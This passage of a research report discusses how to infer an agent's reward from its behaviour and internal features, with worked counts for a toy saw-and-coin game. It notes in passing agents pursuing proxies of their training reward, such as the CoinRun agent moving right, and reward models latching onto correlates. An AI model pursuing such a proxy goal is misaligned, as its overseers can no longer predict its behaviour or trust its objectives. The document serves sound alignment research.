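An experimenter who can create any transitions between states needs few environments to work out an agent's rewards. The agent first chooses between pairs of states, and each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. For seven states, placing every reward within 1% of the range takes about 13 environments (three to find the best state, three to find the worst and seven to adjust the odds). In Amin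 and Singh's simulations with 100-square mazes, by contrast, the best inference from a single maze still had an error of more than 5 on a scale of 10.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, similarly conclude that when teaching a reward to an agent, even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some ambiguity. Their algorithm therefore selects informative environments first, then the feedback within them. The rewards it taught worked better in new environments than those taught with a uniform choice.

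*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that no number of environments can identify the full reward if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. Suppose the sky above the row of cells is sometimes blue and sometimes grey. An agent that gets a reward for blue skies behaves exactly like one that doesn't, because neither can change the sky's colour. A channel that tracked expected reward could still reveal the difference, since in the agent that gets the reward, its activation would rise when the sky turned blue.

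Amin and Singh's method also assumes that the agent sees everything and acts optimally in every new environment. Arghal and colleagues note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that this assumption is unlikely to hold for language-model agents. It doesn't hold for the CoinRun agent either. That agent might jump over a saw with no coin behind it only because it had to jump over every saw in training.

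### What the agent takes the world to be

Knowing an agent's reward would not be enough to predict its behaviour somewhere new. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, aiming for as many successes as possible. It knows exactly how often each treatment succeeds in the patients it has seen, and how success relates to their blood pressure. They ask what it will do for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level.

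Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that agree on everything in the original data. Under one, the first treatment would succeed in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%. Under the other, the success rates would be 80% and 40%. The AI could have learned either model, so an observer can't predict its choice. If the AI knows that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision in advance. Observing the AI in several environments narrows the range of choices it might make, but the range widens again if the AI might be pursuing a proxy for success.

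Richens and colleagues recover an agent's model of its world from its policy when they know its goals. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to solve the reverse problem, which is to recover the goals from the agent's behaviour when the world is known. An observer who knows neither the goals nor the world has to infer both from the same behaviour.

Affordance features could help narrow down an agent's goals. In the earlier example, an agent jumps over a saw. If it treats the saw as something it can walk through unharmed, walking would return *x* + 0.9 and jumping only 0.8, so the jump would show that *x*, the value it places on touching saws, is below −0.1. If the agent registers that the saw kills, the same jump is consistent with complete indifference to saws. A channel that responds to lethal things, and that changes the agent's choices when edited, would support the second reading. This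 would change what we can infer about the agent's goal from its behaviour, though it would not identify the goal.

### Counting the possible rewards

The game is small enough that we can count how much a grouping would help, though the count is this report's own reasoning and not a published result. Suppose walking into each of the seven things (saw, lava, crate, wall, coin, gem and floor) is worth −1, 0 or +1 to the agent. There are then 3⁷ = 2,187 possible reward functions.

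Suppose a researcher finds that the network sorts the seven things into five groups, and that things in the same group must be worth the same. Then 3⁵ = 243 rewards remain, a ninth of the original number. Each group's value could still be positive or negative, so the agent might seek out saws and lava or avoid them.

The closest published result is a theorem by Rolland and colleagues about rewards that are weighted sums of known features. With fewer features, the weights are easier to identify from agents in two environments. But Rolland and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on those features, and a researcher who gets the features from a network has to justify that assumption.

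The assumption that everything in a group is worth the same is justified for some kinds of grouping but not others. Bisimulation and affordance coding both give five groups, but bisimulation puts the gem with the floor and affordance coding puts it with the coin. Only the coin has a reward in the actual game, so the assumption holds for the bisimulation groups but not for the affordance groups. A researcher who applied it to the affordance groups would discard the true reward along with the false ones.

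If an agent's network merges gems with the floor, that is evidence that gems are worthless to the agent, because an agent that can't tell the two apart can't prefer one to the other, and floor is presumably worth nothing. Separating them is much weaker evidence that gems have a reward, because many networks keep distinctions they don't need. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of networks merge the two when gems are worthless, and 2% do so by mistake when gems have a reward. Merging then multiplies the odds that gems are worthless by 30, while separating multiplies the odds that gems have a reward by only 0.98/0.40, or about 2.5.

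By contrast, a channel that responds equally to gems and coins would be useful to an agent that collects coins, gems or both, and to one that avoids both. It shows that the agent registers what it can pick up, but we can't tell from it which of them, if either, earns the reward.

### When the groups mislead

The inference from groups to goals can fail even if the researcher has found the groups correctly, because a network may separate two things for purely instrumental reasons. For example, a clumsy agent in the game separates saws from crates, although neither is worth anything in itself. Someone who treated every distinction as a preference would wrongly conclude that the agent cares about crates for their own sake.

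A network may also keep distinctions from earlier training, such as separating gems from the floor after gems stop earning a reward. Brown and Young's maze agents kept some of their attraction to features of an earlier goal, so a leftover distinction might affect behaviour. To tell a leftover distinction from a current goal, one would have to edit the feature and see whether the agent's choices change.

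The reward may depend on something the researcher did not probe for. The 2,187 rewards all concern what the agent touches, so they don't include the reward of an agent that wants to move right, as the CoinRun agent seems to, or of one that wants gems only under a blue sky. They also leave out shaped rewards, such as 0.45 for coming near a coin. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a related problem, which is that one can always add further conditions to a goal. Winning a tennis match, for example, is a different goal from winning it in under a certain time. Using more probes helps, but a researcher can't tell from the list of probes whether it is complete.

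Finally, features can change in situations unlike those in training. A network might merge gems with the floor because every gem it saw was small and dull, and then respond to a large, bright gem as it does to a coin. In CoinRun, the direction that had picked out coins no longer did so cleanly after experimenters moved the coins. A merger is therefore evidence only about the situations in which someone has checked it.

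It is also hard to show in practice that a network doesn't distinguish gem from floor. Even if one channel responds the same way to both, other channels may encode the difference, and a probe that fails to find it may just be a poor probe.

### What each coding would reveal

The table roughly compares the four codings in the same game, showing how many of the 2,187 rewards would remain possible if a researcher could read each kind of information perfectly. For the last two rows, the researcher must also know how the game works, that each jump carries a penalty of 0.2, and that the agent acts optimally.

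| What the researcher reads | Coding | Rewards that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Which thing is ahead | object | 2,187 |
| What would happen if the agent acted on it | affordance | 2,187 |
| The agent's best move | policy | 72 |
| The best return the agent can expect | value | 8 |

A researcher can use object coding to learn which things the agent could have goals about. If the agent has no feature for gems, it probably doesn't seek them. If it has one, every reward on the list is still possible.

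Policy coding leaves 72 possible rewards, the same number as watching the agent's choices would. In 64 of them, the coin is worth +1. In the other 8, the coin is worth 0, and the agent jumps because saws, lava and crates have negative rewards. A policy feature can still reveal the agent's choices in advance, as in Sokoban. Adding the bisimulation groups to the policy would reduce the 72 to 20.

Value coding leaves only 8 possible goals. In all of them, the coin is worth +1 and the gem, the floor and the wall are worth 0. They differ only in whether saws, lava and crates are each bad in themselves or merely in the way. A Q-network's estimates for bad moves would settle this too, if they were accurate for moves the network rarely makes.

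There is a general reason why values say so much. Rolland and colleagues cite a theorem about agents that maximise reward plus a bonus of weight λ for varying their actions. For any policy π of this kind and any list of values *v*, exactly one reward makes the policy optimal and gives it those values:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Many rewards fit the same policy because an observer who sees only the policy can choose *v* freely. Reading *v* from the network would remove that freedom.

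The values we can read belong to the critic, which learns to predict the training reward. At best, the formula would return a reward that the programmers already knew. The critic's values also may not match the actor's goal, as in Koch and colleagues' CoinRun agent. Combining that actor's policy with that critic's values would give a reward that describes neither the actor nor the critic.

Value features can also easily track correlates of reward instead of reward itself, because anything that regularly accompanies reward helps to predict it. Reward models, which researchers train to predict what people want, have the same weakness. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) warns that they may detect features that merely occur together with reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), a simulated robot arm moved slightly faster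 in the better examples, and the learned reward then encouraged it to spin fast. Removing irrelevant inputs doesn't always help. In a feeding task, the misleading correlation involved the distance between spoon and target, which the true reward depended on.

Changing the scene can expose such a correlate. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), models had to learn a feature that depended on a robot arm's distance from a laptop. When people corrected only the arm's movements, every model learned to respond to the area around where the laptop and a nearby cup had originally been. After people moved the laptop away, a model that represented relations between objects learned nearly the right feature.

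An affordance code can stay the same when the reward changes, so it may generalise best of the four. For the same reason, it says least about what the agent wants. (It can still be tied to appearance, and then it will fail on a saw that looks different.)

### Testing whether affordance features help

None of the experiments described in this report compared inferences of the same agents' goals with and without affordance features, though such a comparison may exist. The closest is Lopes and colleagues' experiment with a humanoid robot, but the robot's knowledge of affordances came from its own model of objects, not from features inside the agent whose goal it was inferring.

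To test this directly, an experimenter could train many agents in the row-of-cells game with different rewards, some of them misleading, so that they end up with different goals. One group of analysts would see only the agents' behaviour. A second would see the behaviour and the channels that had passed the tests for affordance coding, and a third would see the behaviour and the same number of randomly chosen channels. Each group would then predict what each agent does in levels unlike its training, such as one where a lamp shows that the saws are harmless or a gem lies on a side path. Affordance features should help most with the lamp, where the prediction depends on whether the agent registers the change. They should help much less with the gem, because every agent that can pick things up may represent it in the same way.
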